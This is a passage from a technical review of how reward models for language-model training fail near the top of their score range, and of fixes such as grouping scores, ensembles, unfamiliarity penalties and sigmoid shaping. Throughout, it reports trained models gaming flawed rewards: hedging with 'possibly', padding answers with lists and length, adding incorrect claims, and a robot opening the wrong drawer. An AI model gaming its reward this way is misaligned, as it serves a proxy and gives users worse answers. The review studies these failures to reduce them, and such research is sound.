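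The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because the researchers counted ties as errors. The figures measure how often the rubric and GPT-4.1 preferred the same response on 1,000 prompts, with strong pairs from Qwen3-8B and weak pairs from the base model. If a rubric gives both responses the same score on a share t of pairs, and picks the preferred response in a share a of the rest, its measured accuracy is (1 − t)·a. An accuracy of 40% could mean that the rubric ties on half the pairs and is right on about 80% of the others, or that it never ties and does worse than chance.

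Two strong responses will often meet the same criteria, so ties may explain much of the difference between 40–49% accuracy on strong pairs and 66–70% on weak ones. Because ties count as errors, any new criterion that breaks them can raise accuracy, even a meaningless one. If the revised rubrics had broken ties at random on an extra 18% of the strong pairs, accuracy would have risen by about 9 points, which is the whole improvement from 40.3% to 49.2%. GPT-4.1 had to choose a winner for every pair, so a rubric that correctly scored two responses as equally good was always marked wrong. The rise in win rates is better evidence that the new criteria captured real differences.

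For comparison, the researchers trained Bradley-Terry reward models on GPT-4.1's choices in the health domain. Pairs from the base model led to a win rate of 26.8%, strong pairs to 22.4%, and both together to 30.7%. Adding the strong pairs to the base model's pairs raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score, so the researchers suspect that the reward model learned superficial features that appealed to GPT-4.1. But they used only about 5,000 pairs of each kind and made ten passes through the data, which can cause overfitting. Developers usually stop after one pass to avoid this. The researchers also note that other groups have trained good reward models on such responses with far more data.

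Rubrics also have weaknesses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined about 13,000 criteria and found that 90% of the weight rewarded a response for including something. Training raised the share of these criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share for criteria about what to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also became longer and contained more incorrect claims. Revising a rubric by comparing two strong answers and adding criteria for what one of them lacks could strengthen this bias, unless the revisions also add penalties.

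### When the best responses are equally good

*Discretizing Reward Models* (June 2026) gives a nearly opposite diagnosis. It argues that many prompts have several equally good answers, that reward models score these answers differently, and that training then reinforces whatever causes the differences.

The paper treats true quality u as a whole number, so that responses fall into classes of equal quality. For two responses a and b with scores r(a) and r(b), and a tolerance ε below which a gap counts as a tie, the two measures mentioned earlier are

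discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given u(a) > u(b))

specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given u(a) = u(b)).

One example asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. A widely used Skywork reward model scored Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, at −1.3, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing there, scored −18.8. With a tolerance of 3 points, the paper reports a discriminative ability of 83% for this model but a specificity of 25%. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the 18-point gap between the two correct answers implies that one person in 66 million would choose Farah over Djokovic. At β = 1, training to the penalised optimum would multiply the odds of answering Djokovic rather than Farah by the same factor.

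Such gaps can arise when the training data require the reward model to rank equally good responses. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method that trains the reward model to widen the score gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group. In one group, these were "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", two correct answers with the same meaning, which scored 7.72 and 7.47. The reward model can widen that gap only by learning to prefer a particular wording.

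A language model can learn such a preference too, because it depends on the text and is not random. The *Discretizing* paper models a score as s·u plus a uniform error between −s/2 and s/2, where s is the distance between the average scores of neighbouring classes. With no tolerance, this reward model has perfect discriminative ability because it always scores the better response higher, but it almost never gives equally good responses the same score. Raising the tolerance ε, measured in units of s, increases specificity, which is ε(2 − ε), but lowers discriminative ability between neighbouring classes, which is 1 − ε²/2. Their average peaks at 5/6. With two classes, a single cut-off halfway between their average scores makes both measures perfect.

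In practice, developers don't know where to place the cut-offs. The paper's method estimates them with dropout, which randomly switches off a small share of a network's internal values. The reward model scores each response four times with 2% dropout, and the spread of those scores measures its uncertainty. The method treats the scores as normally distributed and calculates the probability that two responses' scores differ by less than a chosen amount Δ. It then groups responses so that this probability exceeds a threshold for every pair in a group. The groups receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on, in order of average score.

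For the Skywork models, Δ was 10 and the threshold was 0.8. Suppose two responses score 12 and 6, each with a standard deviation of 3. The probability that they differ by less than 10 is about 0.83, so they can share a group. If the lower score were 4, the probability would be 0.68 and they could not. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 6 implies that 99.75% of people prefer the higher-scoring response, so the method ignores differences that are nearly certain according to the reward model. Taking more dropout samples did not improve the results, which suggests that the choice of Δ matters more than the estimate of uncertainty.

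The researchers tested the method on the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, where prompts can have several correct answers. They treated two scores as tied if the gap between them was within 10% of the normalised range of scores for the prompt. The table gives each result before and after grouping.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Prompts with every correct answer above every incorrect one |
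|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

Before grouping, all four reward models gave clearly different scores to more than half of the equally good pairs. Grouping raised specificity but also merged correct answers with incorrect ones. For GRM, an open reward model, the share of prompts with complete separation fell by more than half. The paper calls the loss of discriminative ability modest, which is fair for the Skywork models but not for GRM.

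The training results supported the method more strongly. In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained reward models on pairs that mostly taught correct instruction-following, but 10% or 20% of the pairs taught a preference for hedging words such as "possibly". When they trained a language model on the raw scores with the 20% mixture, it followed instructions better at first, then hedged more and more until its answers got worse. One answer to a riddle repeated "possibly" throughout. With grouped scores, hedging increased much less and the model still did the task.

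They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against four public reward models, using two strengths of KL penalty and three runs of each combination. They tested the results on school mathematics, competition mathematics and instruction-following. Grouping clearly improved results in ten of the 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the others. An improvement counted as clear if it exceeded one standard deviation. That is a lenient standard with three runs, but if the improvements were due to chance, there should have been some clear losses too.

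Much of the benefit of grouping scores came from keeping training from making the model worse. The untrained Llama model solved 47.2% of the competition problems. Under the weaker penalty, training on GRM's raw scores reduced this to 39.5%, while grouped scores kept it at 45.9%. Grouping did not always prevent damage. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, one of the three grouped runs failed and pulled the average down from 51.6% to 33.4%. The paper counts this as no clear difference because the runs varied so much.

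### Why training needs some spread in the scores

If grouping goes too far, a language model has little left to learn from. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow whenever the responses a model is likely to give have nearly the same score, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. The time needed to raise average quality by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the lower bound on this time is ten times higher.

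Each response changes the language model in proportion to how far its score is from the average, so when all the likely responses score about the same, the changes are tiny. Razin and colleagues show that the changes can't grow quickly during training either, so the model stays near its starting point for a long time.

In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against several reward models and used ArmoRM's score as the gold reward. They built one of the reward models by squeezing the gold reward's scores together without changing their order. After they rescaled the models to make them comparable, this model's scores had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five ordinary reward models. Its accuracy was 100%, while the ordinary models ordered only 59 to 66% of the language model's own responses correctly. But gold reward rose much more slowly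 in training with the perfectly accurate model than with the ordinary ones. In the first two passes through the prompts, training with one ordinary reward model raised gold reward more than training with the gold reward did.

After one pass, the variance of the scores correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold reward, while accuracy on the model's own responses correlated at −0.28. These correlations are weak evidence about reward models in general, because so few were tested and one was built to make the point. The advantage of high variance was also temporary. With longer training, gold reward levelled off sooner under the ordinary reward models, and could fall.

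*Discretizing Reward Models* argues that the source of the variance in scores matters more than its amount. Some of the variance comes from differences between classes of quality, and the rest, which is spurious, comes from differences within them. In the paper's two-class model, the spurious part is always s²/12, where s is the gap between the classes' mean scores. If half the responses are good, the variance between classes is s²/4, so 25% of the total is spurious. The spurious share rises to 48% when 90% of responses are good, and to 89% when 99% are.

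Successful training makes its own reward signal worse, because once nearly all responses are good, most of the remaining differences in their scores are irrelevant to quality. GRPO can amplify the problem because it usually divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. A group of equally good responses with tiny differences in score can then change the model as much as a group with large score differences that reflect quality.

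The opposite problem also appears in practice. *ConRub-Med* (2026) trained a language model on medical questions with rubric scores. The share of response groups with all scores tied rose from 2.8% in the first pass through the data to 7.7% in the third, when 85% of the ties were at the maximum score. The model learns nothing from such groups. The researchers used a language model as a judge to compare responses within 847 tied groups and got usable preferences from only 90. The responses in most of these groups may therefore have been equally good, at least as far as the judge could tell.

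### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

The theorem in *Chasing the Tail* describes the optimum, which most training runs never reach. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which errors matter along the way. In the simplest version of their model, each response y has its own adjustable weight, whose logarithm changes at the rate

π(y)·(r(y) − average score),

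where π(y) is the response's current probability. A response gains weight only if it scores above the current average, and it gains slowly if it is rare.

Two kinds of error are therefore mostly harmless. If a bad response gets the wrong score but still scores below the starting average, training won't make it more likely. If a response is very unlikely at the start, its score hardly affects a short run. But the threshold for "very unlikely" shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so rare, high-scoring errors can still be dangerous in long runs. Shang and colleagues also assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1, which excludes the enormous scores that heavy-tailed rewards can produce.

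Other errors speed up training. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and that the base model gives the mediocre response 10% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time. The average reward is −0.82, so at first the logarithm of the mediocre response's weight grows about 89 times as fast as that of the best one. The language model can come to give the mediocre response almost every time, and training then takes very long to shift it to the best one. If the reward model mistakenly scores the mediocre response at −1, training avoids this delay. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large when the best response is rare enough.

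They found a similar effect when training a small Qwen model to satisfy two constraints at once. If one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. In some cases, though, the model learned both quickly with partial credit and failed without it.

Shang and colleagues also adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore a ranking error if the worse responses score below the language model's average. Across 13 reward models, the adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so whether errors fall above or below the average explains only part of what makes a reward model useful.

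An experiment with robots shows that an error can grow without reaching the top of the scale. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot controller to open the middle drawer, using a reward model that scores camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. When the controller was trained on the simulator's record of success instead, success rose without a clear increase in wrong-drawer failures.

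The reward model scored a successful attempt above a failed one 85% of the time overall, but only 54% of the time when the failed attempt opened the wrong drawer. The overall figure was high because most failures were clumsy attempts that got nowhere. Wrong-drawer attempts scored far above the average attempt, and that was enough for training to make them more common. The researchers used the same reasoning to predict which of three arrangements of a block-stacking task would go wrong. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong object from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they picked and did not raise it in the other two.

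This reward model scores robots rather than text, but the mechanism depends only on the scores. Early in training, errors do the most harm on common responses that score well above the average. As the average rises, fewer wrong responses exceed it, so errors near the top of the range matter most.

### Should a reward model separate excellent from great?

*Chasing the Tail* recommends finding more differences among the best responses, while *Discretizing Reward Models* recommends ignoring many of those differences. These recommendations conflict when applied to the same pair of responses. Treating the two as tied discards useful information if one is better, but scoring them differently when they are equally good teaches the language model something irrelevant.

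The percentile model gives a rough estimate of the harm done by a tie. If a reward model gives the whole top tenth the same score and ranks everything else correctly, strong optimisation leads to a win rate of 0.95 against the base model, halfway between the results of ranking the top tenth correctly and reversing it. The loss looks small because strong models all have similar win rates against the base model. In direct comparisons, a model that always gave responses from the top 1% would beat one that drew evenly from the top 10% 95% of the time.

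The harm from a false distinction is harder to calculate because it has no obvious limit. Preferring one correct answer to another does no harm at first, but in the hedging experiment the language model later exaggerated the feature until its answers got worse. The percentile model cannot represent this because it includes only responses that the base model already gives. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on tied pairs made DPO rely less on irrelevant features overall, which supports the concern about false distinctions.

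Shang and colleagues' results suggest that scores should separate the best response from a merely good one when the difference is real, because a good response with nearly the top score can make training less effective. Grouping scores may widen the gap if the good response falls into a lower group, but if both fall into the same group, training no longer rewards the best response more.

Each paper also tested its advice where its premise was likely to hold. *Chasing the Tail* excluded creative writing from its general prompts and kept questions for which one response could be objectively better. *Discretizing* measured success on mathematics and checkable instructions, where all correct answers count equally. Neither set of tests shows how often the top responses to ordinary requests differ in quality.

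If enough people judge each pair of high-scoring responses, their judgements could show whether most pairs differ slightly in quality or most are tied and a few differ clearly. Suppose two annotators agree on 58% of pairs. This would happen if every pair had a slightly better response that 70% of people preferred, or if three quarters of the pairs were exact ties and the rest had a clear winner that 90% preferred. Ten judgements per pair would distinguish the two cases, because the second would produce many even splits and some nearly unanimous votes. Asking the same people again later would show whether an even split reflects indifference or stable differences in taste.

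A training experiment could then test the advice. Researchers would train three copies of the same language model on the same prompts, one with raw scores, one with grouped scores, and one with scores from a reward model given extra data on pairs of strong responses. People would compare the copies' responses and could declare a tie. If the differences among top scores are real, then late in the run the copy trained on grouped scores should fall behind the one whose reward model had extra data. If the differences are mostly spurious, training on raw scores should keep changing the style of the responses after people stop seeing any improvement.

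## Can the highest scores be made more trustworthy?

The most direct way to make the highest scores more trustworthy is to have people compare more pairs of very high-scoring responses, because few such pairs have been compared so far. Researchers have also tried combining several reward models, lowering the scores of unfamiliar responses and flattening the top of the scale, none of which requires new human judgements.

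### New comparisons near the top

Ordinary sampling yields few such comparisons. Two independent responses to a prompt both rank in its top 1% only once in 10,000 pairs, so 44,000 comparisons would contain about four such pairs. If each response is the best of 16 samples, it ranks in the top 1% about 15% of the time, and 15,000 comparisons would contain about 330 such pairs.

Bai and colleagues went further with a method they called iterated online training. They trained the best language model they could against their current reward model and had crowdworkers compare its responses. They then trained new reward models and language models on the old and new comparisons together, and repeated the process roughly once a week for about five weeks. Reinforcement learning makes a model's responses more alike, which limits what people can learn from comparing them, so the researchers gave crowdworkers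 several versions of the model at once.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to earlier ones, but the new models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment on helpfulness. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from their earliest language model and another on an equally large mixture, with about a third each from the earliest model, best-of-n sampling and models already trained by reinforcement learning. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter language model against each reward model with the same settings. Crowdworkers compared versions from different points in the two runs and clearly preferred those trained with the mixture.

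This is good evidence that the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number. It doesn't prove that the new responses' higher scores made the difference. Bai and colleagues thought their crowdworkers had probably improved over the project, so the later comparisons may also have had better labels. Each run took some of its training prompts from its own comparisons, so the prompts differed too.

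Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, followed the process over four rounds. In each round, a 410-million-parameter language model answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs in place of people. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model and trained the language model against it, starting again from the original version. In the first round, gold reward collapsed to negative values once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences.

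Reward models trained on all the comparisons collected so far did best, but by the fourth round they had four times as much data as in the first. Two other versions of the experiment kept the amount of data constant by using only the newest comparisons or a sample from every round. Both avoided the collapse, so fresh comparisons helped even without a larger dataset.

The gains shrank after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. In every round, the distributions of the two reward models' scores grew closer until the language model's responses resembled the newest comparisons, then moved apart again as training continued. New data therefore extend the range in which scores are reliable, but each round of training can go beyond it. Starting each round from the previous round's language model worked much worse. That model over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered,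 with an average gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth.

The quality of the compared responses also seems to matter. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate responses from 0 to 9, then used pairs of those responses to train a language model with DPO. The trained model scored 9.35 points higher on average across several benchmarks when the chosen responses were rated at least 8 than when they were rated 6 or less, with the distribution of rating gaps kept the same. The gain was only about 1.4 points when the researchers added the same preference for high ratings to a dataset they had already improved in other ways.

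This experiment supports collecting pairs of strong responses, but it doesn't test a reward model. DPO trains the language model directly on the chosen responses, so better ones may help by giving it better examples. He and colleagues also found that results were best when each pair contained one response from the model in training and one from another model, and either could win. When the winners always came from one source and the losers from the other, performance fell sharply, possibly because the model learned to recognise the source instead of the quality. A reward model could learn to do the same if its new comparisons mostly showed the latest language model beating an older one.

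### Disagreement between reward models

Another repair, which requires no new comparisons, is to train several reward models, known as an ensemble, on the existing ones. If their errors differ, a response that one of them scores far too high should get lower scores from the others.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested three ways of combining the scores r_1 to r_k of k reward models:

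average: r̄ = (r_1 + … + r_k)/k

worst case: the lowest of r_1, …, r_k

variance penalty: r̄ − λ·(average of (r_i − r̄)²).

Suppose five reward models give a good response scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and a bad one scores of 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 7.0. The bad response has the higher average, 2.2 to 2.0. The good response comes out ahead if we use the lowest of the five scores (1.9 to 0.8) or subtract a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 from the average (2.0 to −0.7).

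Taking the lowest score in an ensemble makes sense only if the reward models share a zero point. If one model scores every response to a prompt ten points lower than the others do, it will usually supply the minimum, and the other models will rarely affect the result. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small term to the training loss, η·(r_chosen + r_rejected)², which pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

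The main experiment in *Reward Model Ensembles* used five reward models with 44 million parameters each and a gold reward model with 7 billion. The five started from the same pretrained network and trained on the same data, differing only in the starting values of their scoring layer and the order of the data. When the researchers selected the best of up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles' final gold reward was about 30% higher than a single reward model's. With a quarter of the training labels flipped, it was up to 75% higher. The plain average led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, but the worst-case and variance-penalised scores did not in either case.

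In reinforcement learning, the two cautious scores reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the remaining over-optimisation without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times stronger, which substantially lowered gold reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each copy. For each task and size, all 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but two from different copies picked different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time.

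Ensembles of reward models from different copies worked better than ensembles from a single copy. When summaries were chosen by the average score of five reward models from different copies, they had a win rate of 90% against the starting model. The win rate was 87.3% with five from the same copy and averaged 85.3% with a single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

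The remaining failures came from preferences that all the ensemble's members shared. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, roughly half of the language model's replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chances of error. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to show uncertainty about close decisions but underestimate it far from their training data, where every member may extend the same trend, such as the slight preference people showed for longer summaries.

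Averaging reward models reduces only the part of their error that they don't share. Suppose each model's error has an independent part and a shared part, each with a variance of 1. A single model's error then has a variance of 2, and the average of five models has an error variance of 1.2. More models can bring this close to 1 but never below it. A penalty for variance among the models' scores doesn't help with the shared part either, because an error that all the models make doesn't cause their scores to differ. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that as an ensemble grows, the language model trained against it approaches the optimum for the members' average reward, even if that average is biased.

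### A penalty for unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues address this weakness by measuring how unusual a response is, whether or not several reward models agree about it. Their method takes the internal features that a reward model computes partway through its network, and trains a smaller network to predict them from the same text. This predictor sees only ordinary responses from the base model, so it should predict their features well and make larger errors on unusual ones. The adjusted score is

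r(x,y) − λ·‖P(x,y) − T(x,y)‖²,

where T is the reward model's features, P is the prediction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers rescaled the scores and the errors to the same average and spread before combining them. The method needs prompts but no human labels.

They trained the predictor on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, then tested it on new GSM8K problems and on two other benchmarks. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

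| Benchmark | Score alone | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. But choosing the most familiar response, without using the reward model's score, did almost as well there and better on the other two benchmarks. The results are therefore stronger evidence that unusual answers to these questions tend to be wrong than that the penalty makes high scores informative. Even on GSM8K, the best results came from giving the penalty about 80% of the weight. With 20%, accuracy at n = 512 was only 72.5%.

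In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, even though it ignored the required format for the final number. The penalty moved that answer to 996th and raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Part of the penalty's benefit may therefore come from favouring responses that follow the usual format, and a program could check the format directly.

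Accuracy also depends on which features the predictor has to match. At n = 512 and the same penalty strength, accuracy was 81.0% with the reward model's features and 74.9% with those of a randomly initialised network. A larger predictor matched the reward model's features more closely but gave slightly worse results. Yu and colleagues think it also predicted the features of unfamiliar responses too well.

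The penalty can lead to the wrong choice when an unfamiliar response is better. Suppose a conventional essay has a rescaled score of 1.5 and average unfamiliarity (0 on the rescaled measure), while an original essay has a score of 3 and an unfamiliarity of 2. With λ = 1, the conventional essay ranks higher, by 1.5 to 1. That ranking is right if the original essay's high score is a mistake and wrong if the essay is brilliant, but the adjusted scores are the same in both cases. School mathematics is a weak test of this problem because an original solution earns no more credit than a routine one.

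Yu and colleagues used the base model's responses as a stand-in for the reward model's training data, and the two can differ. If people have compared many excellent responses that the base model rarely produces, the penalty will lower the scores of those responses even though good evidence supports them. A developer who collects new comparisons of high-scoring responses would therefore need to retrain the predictor on those responses too.

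### Bending the scale

The last fix changes how much each extra point of score counts, without changing the reward model. The simplest version is clipping, which replaces every score above a ceiling with the ceiling. Smoother versions subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt from each score, then apply a curve that flattens at the top.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive one such curve from a definition of success. They call a response good if people would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference's score. They want training to make each response more likely according to its probability of being good, so that

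π(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)·σ(r − r_ref)^(1/β).

Penalised reinforcement learning multiplies the base model's probabilities by exp(reward/β). The two agree if the reward is

log σ(r − r_ref).

Subtracting the reference score also removes the arbitrary zero point for each prompt. Without this subtraction, a fixed curve would flatten at a different level of quality for each prompt.

Suppose people prefer response B to the reference 99% of the time and response C 99.9% of the time. Their scores are 4.6 and 6.9 points above the reference, a gap of 2.3. With raw scores and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of C against B by about 10. After the transformation, their rewards are −0.010 and −0.001, and the factor is only 1.01. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 11 billion for raw scores and 1.09 for transformed ones.

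*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability σ(r − r_ref) itself as the reward. The two curves give almost the same extra reward for a 2-point improvement near the top, but very different amounts near the bottom.

| Improvement in score, relative to the reference | Raw score | Clipped at 3 | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From −4 to −2 | 2 | 2 | 1.89 | 0.10 |
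| From 0 to 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| From 4 to 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The log-sigmoid therefore concentrates training on improving the worst responses. If the reference score is too low, the reward flattens before responses become good, and if it is too high for responses to reach, the transformation changes almost nothing. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference at the estimated 85th percentile of the base model's scores for each prompt. For harmlessness, they used the score of a stock refusal.

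In experiments with a small Google language model trained on the dialogue data of Bai and colleagues, the transformed rewards gave better results than raw scores at every KL divergence tested, according to two automatic judges. Models trained with the transformed rewards also produced fewer lists and less often told users to consult a therapist or another professional, a habit Bai and colleagues had noticed in their own over-optimised models.

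Fu and colleagues compared several transformations under harsher conditions, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and one pass through the prompts. The table shows the final model's length-adjusted win rate against the starting model, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running average | 0.0% |
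| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

This form of clipping probably failed because its limits rose with the scores. In a separate test, a lower fixed ceiling reduced over-optimisation. The log-sigmoid result conflicts with the success Wang and colleagues reported. One possible reason is that a log-sigmoid reward has no lower limit, so very bad responses can still produce large negative rewards.

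Large rewards also cause problems largely unrelated to their accuracy. Both groups used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. Fu and colleagues found that very large rewards made the critic unstable. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic, so part of its benefit comes from steadier training. The sigmoid also did little to improve the best version of the language model reached during a run. It mainly kept the model good for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training.

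In a small human check, two of the researchers preferred the sigmoid-trained model's responses in 70.0% and 71.5% of 200 comparisons, close to the 68.5% from an automatic judge. They didn't compare the sigmoid-trained model with one trained on raw scores.

Applying a sigmoid or log-sigmoid to a single reward model's scores doesn't change which response wins best-of-n, because both curves preserve the order of the responses to each prompt. Clipping can only create ties. But both curves can change the winner when a developer adds several rewards together. Wang and colleagues give an example with two rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One response beats the reference 90% of the time on both. Another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same total, about 4.4 points above the references. Adding the log-sigmoids instead gives the logarithm of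 the product of the two probabilities. That product is 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the lopsided one. If people judge the two properties independently, it is the probability that a response is good on both. In best-of-n tests with up to 191 samples, choosing by the sum of log-sigmoids produced more responses that beat the base model's median on both properties than choosing by the raw total did.

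A sigmoid can protect an ensemble in the same way. In the earlier example with five reward models, suppose each model gives the reference a score of 0. Averaging the sigmoids then gives 0.88 for the good response and 0.78 for the bad one, because the bad response's single score of 7.0 can add at most 0.2 to its average.

But a bad response with a very high score still gets nearly the maximum reward. If it scores 10 points above the reference and a good response scores 2 above, their sigmoid rewards are 1.00 and 0.88. At β = 0.1, training still multiplies the odds of the bad response against the good one by about 3.3. With raw scores the factor would be e^80, so the transformation greatly reduces the harm.

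### Better information or less reliance

Measuring the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs of high-scoring responses that people have judged would help distinguish these repairs. Applying a sigmoid or log-sigmoid to the scores cannot change that accuracy, because every pair stays in the same order. It only makes the language model's training depend less on score differences near the top. Grouping scores and stopping best-of-n at a smaller n also reduce reliance on those differences.

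New human comparisons can make the highest scores more accurate, because they record which of two strong responses people prefer. As noted earlier, accuracy improves slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, although new pairs from an improved language model help more than additional pairs from the original one. Revising rubrics using strong responses also adds information, but in the experiments described earlier that information came from a language model's judgement.

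An ensemble of reward models can rank responses more accurately by cancelling independent errors, but it uses only comparisons that people have already made. A familiarity penalty adds information about which responses are ordinary, but this improves accuracy only where unusual responses are usually worse.

Both could also help developers choose which responses people should compare next, such as high-scoring ones on which the reward models disagree or which the predictor flags as unfamiliar. People should also compare some high-scoring responses picked at random, because choosing only by disagreement would have missed the lists and overlong summaries that every model in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles rewarded.
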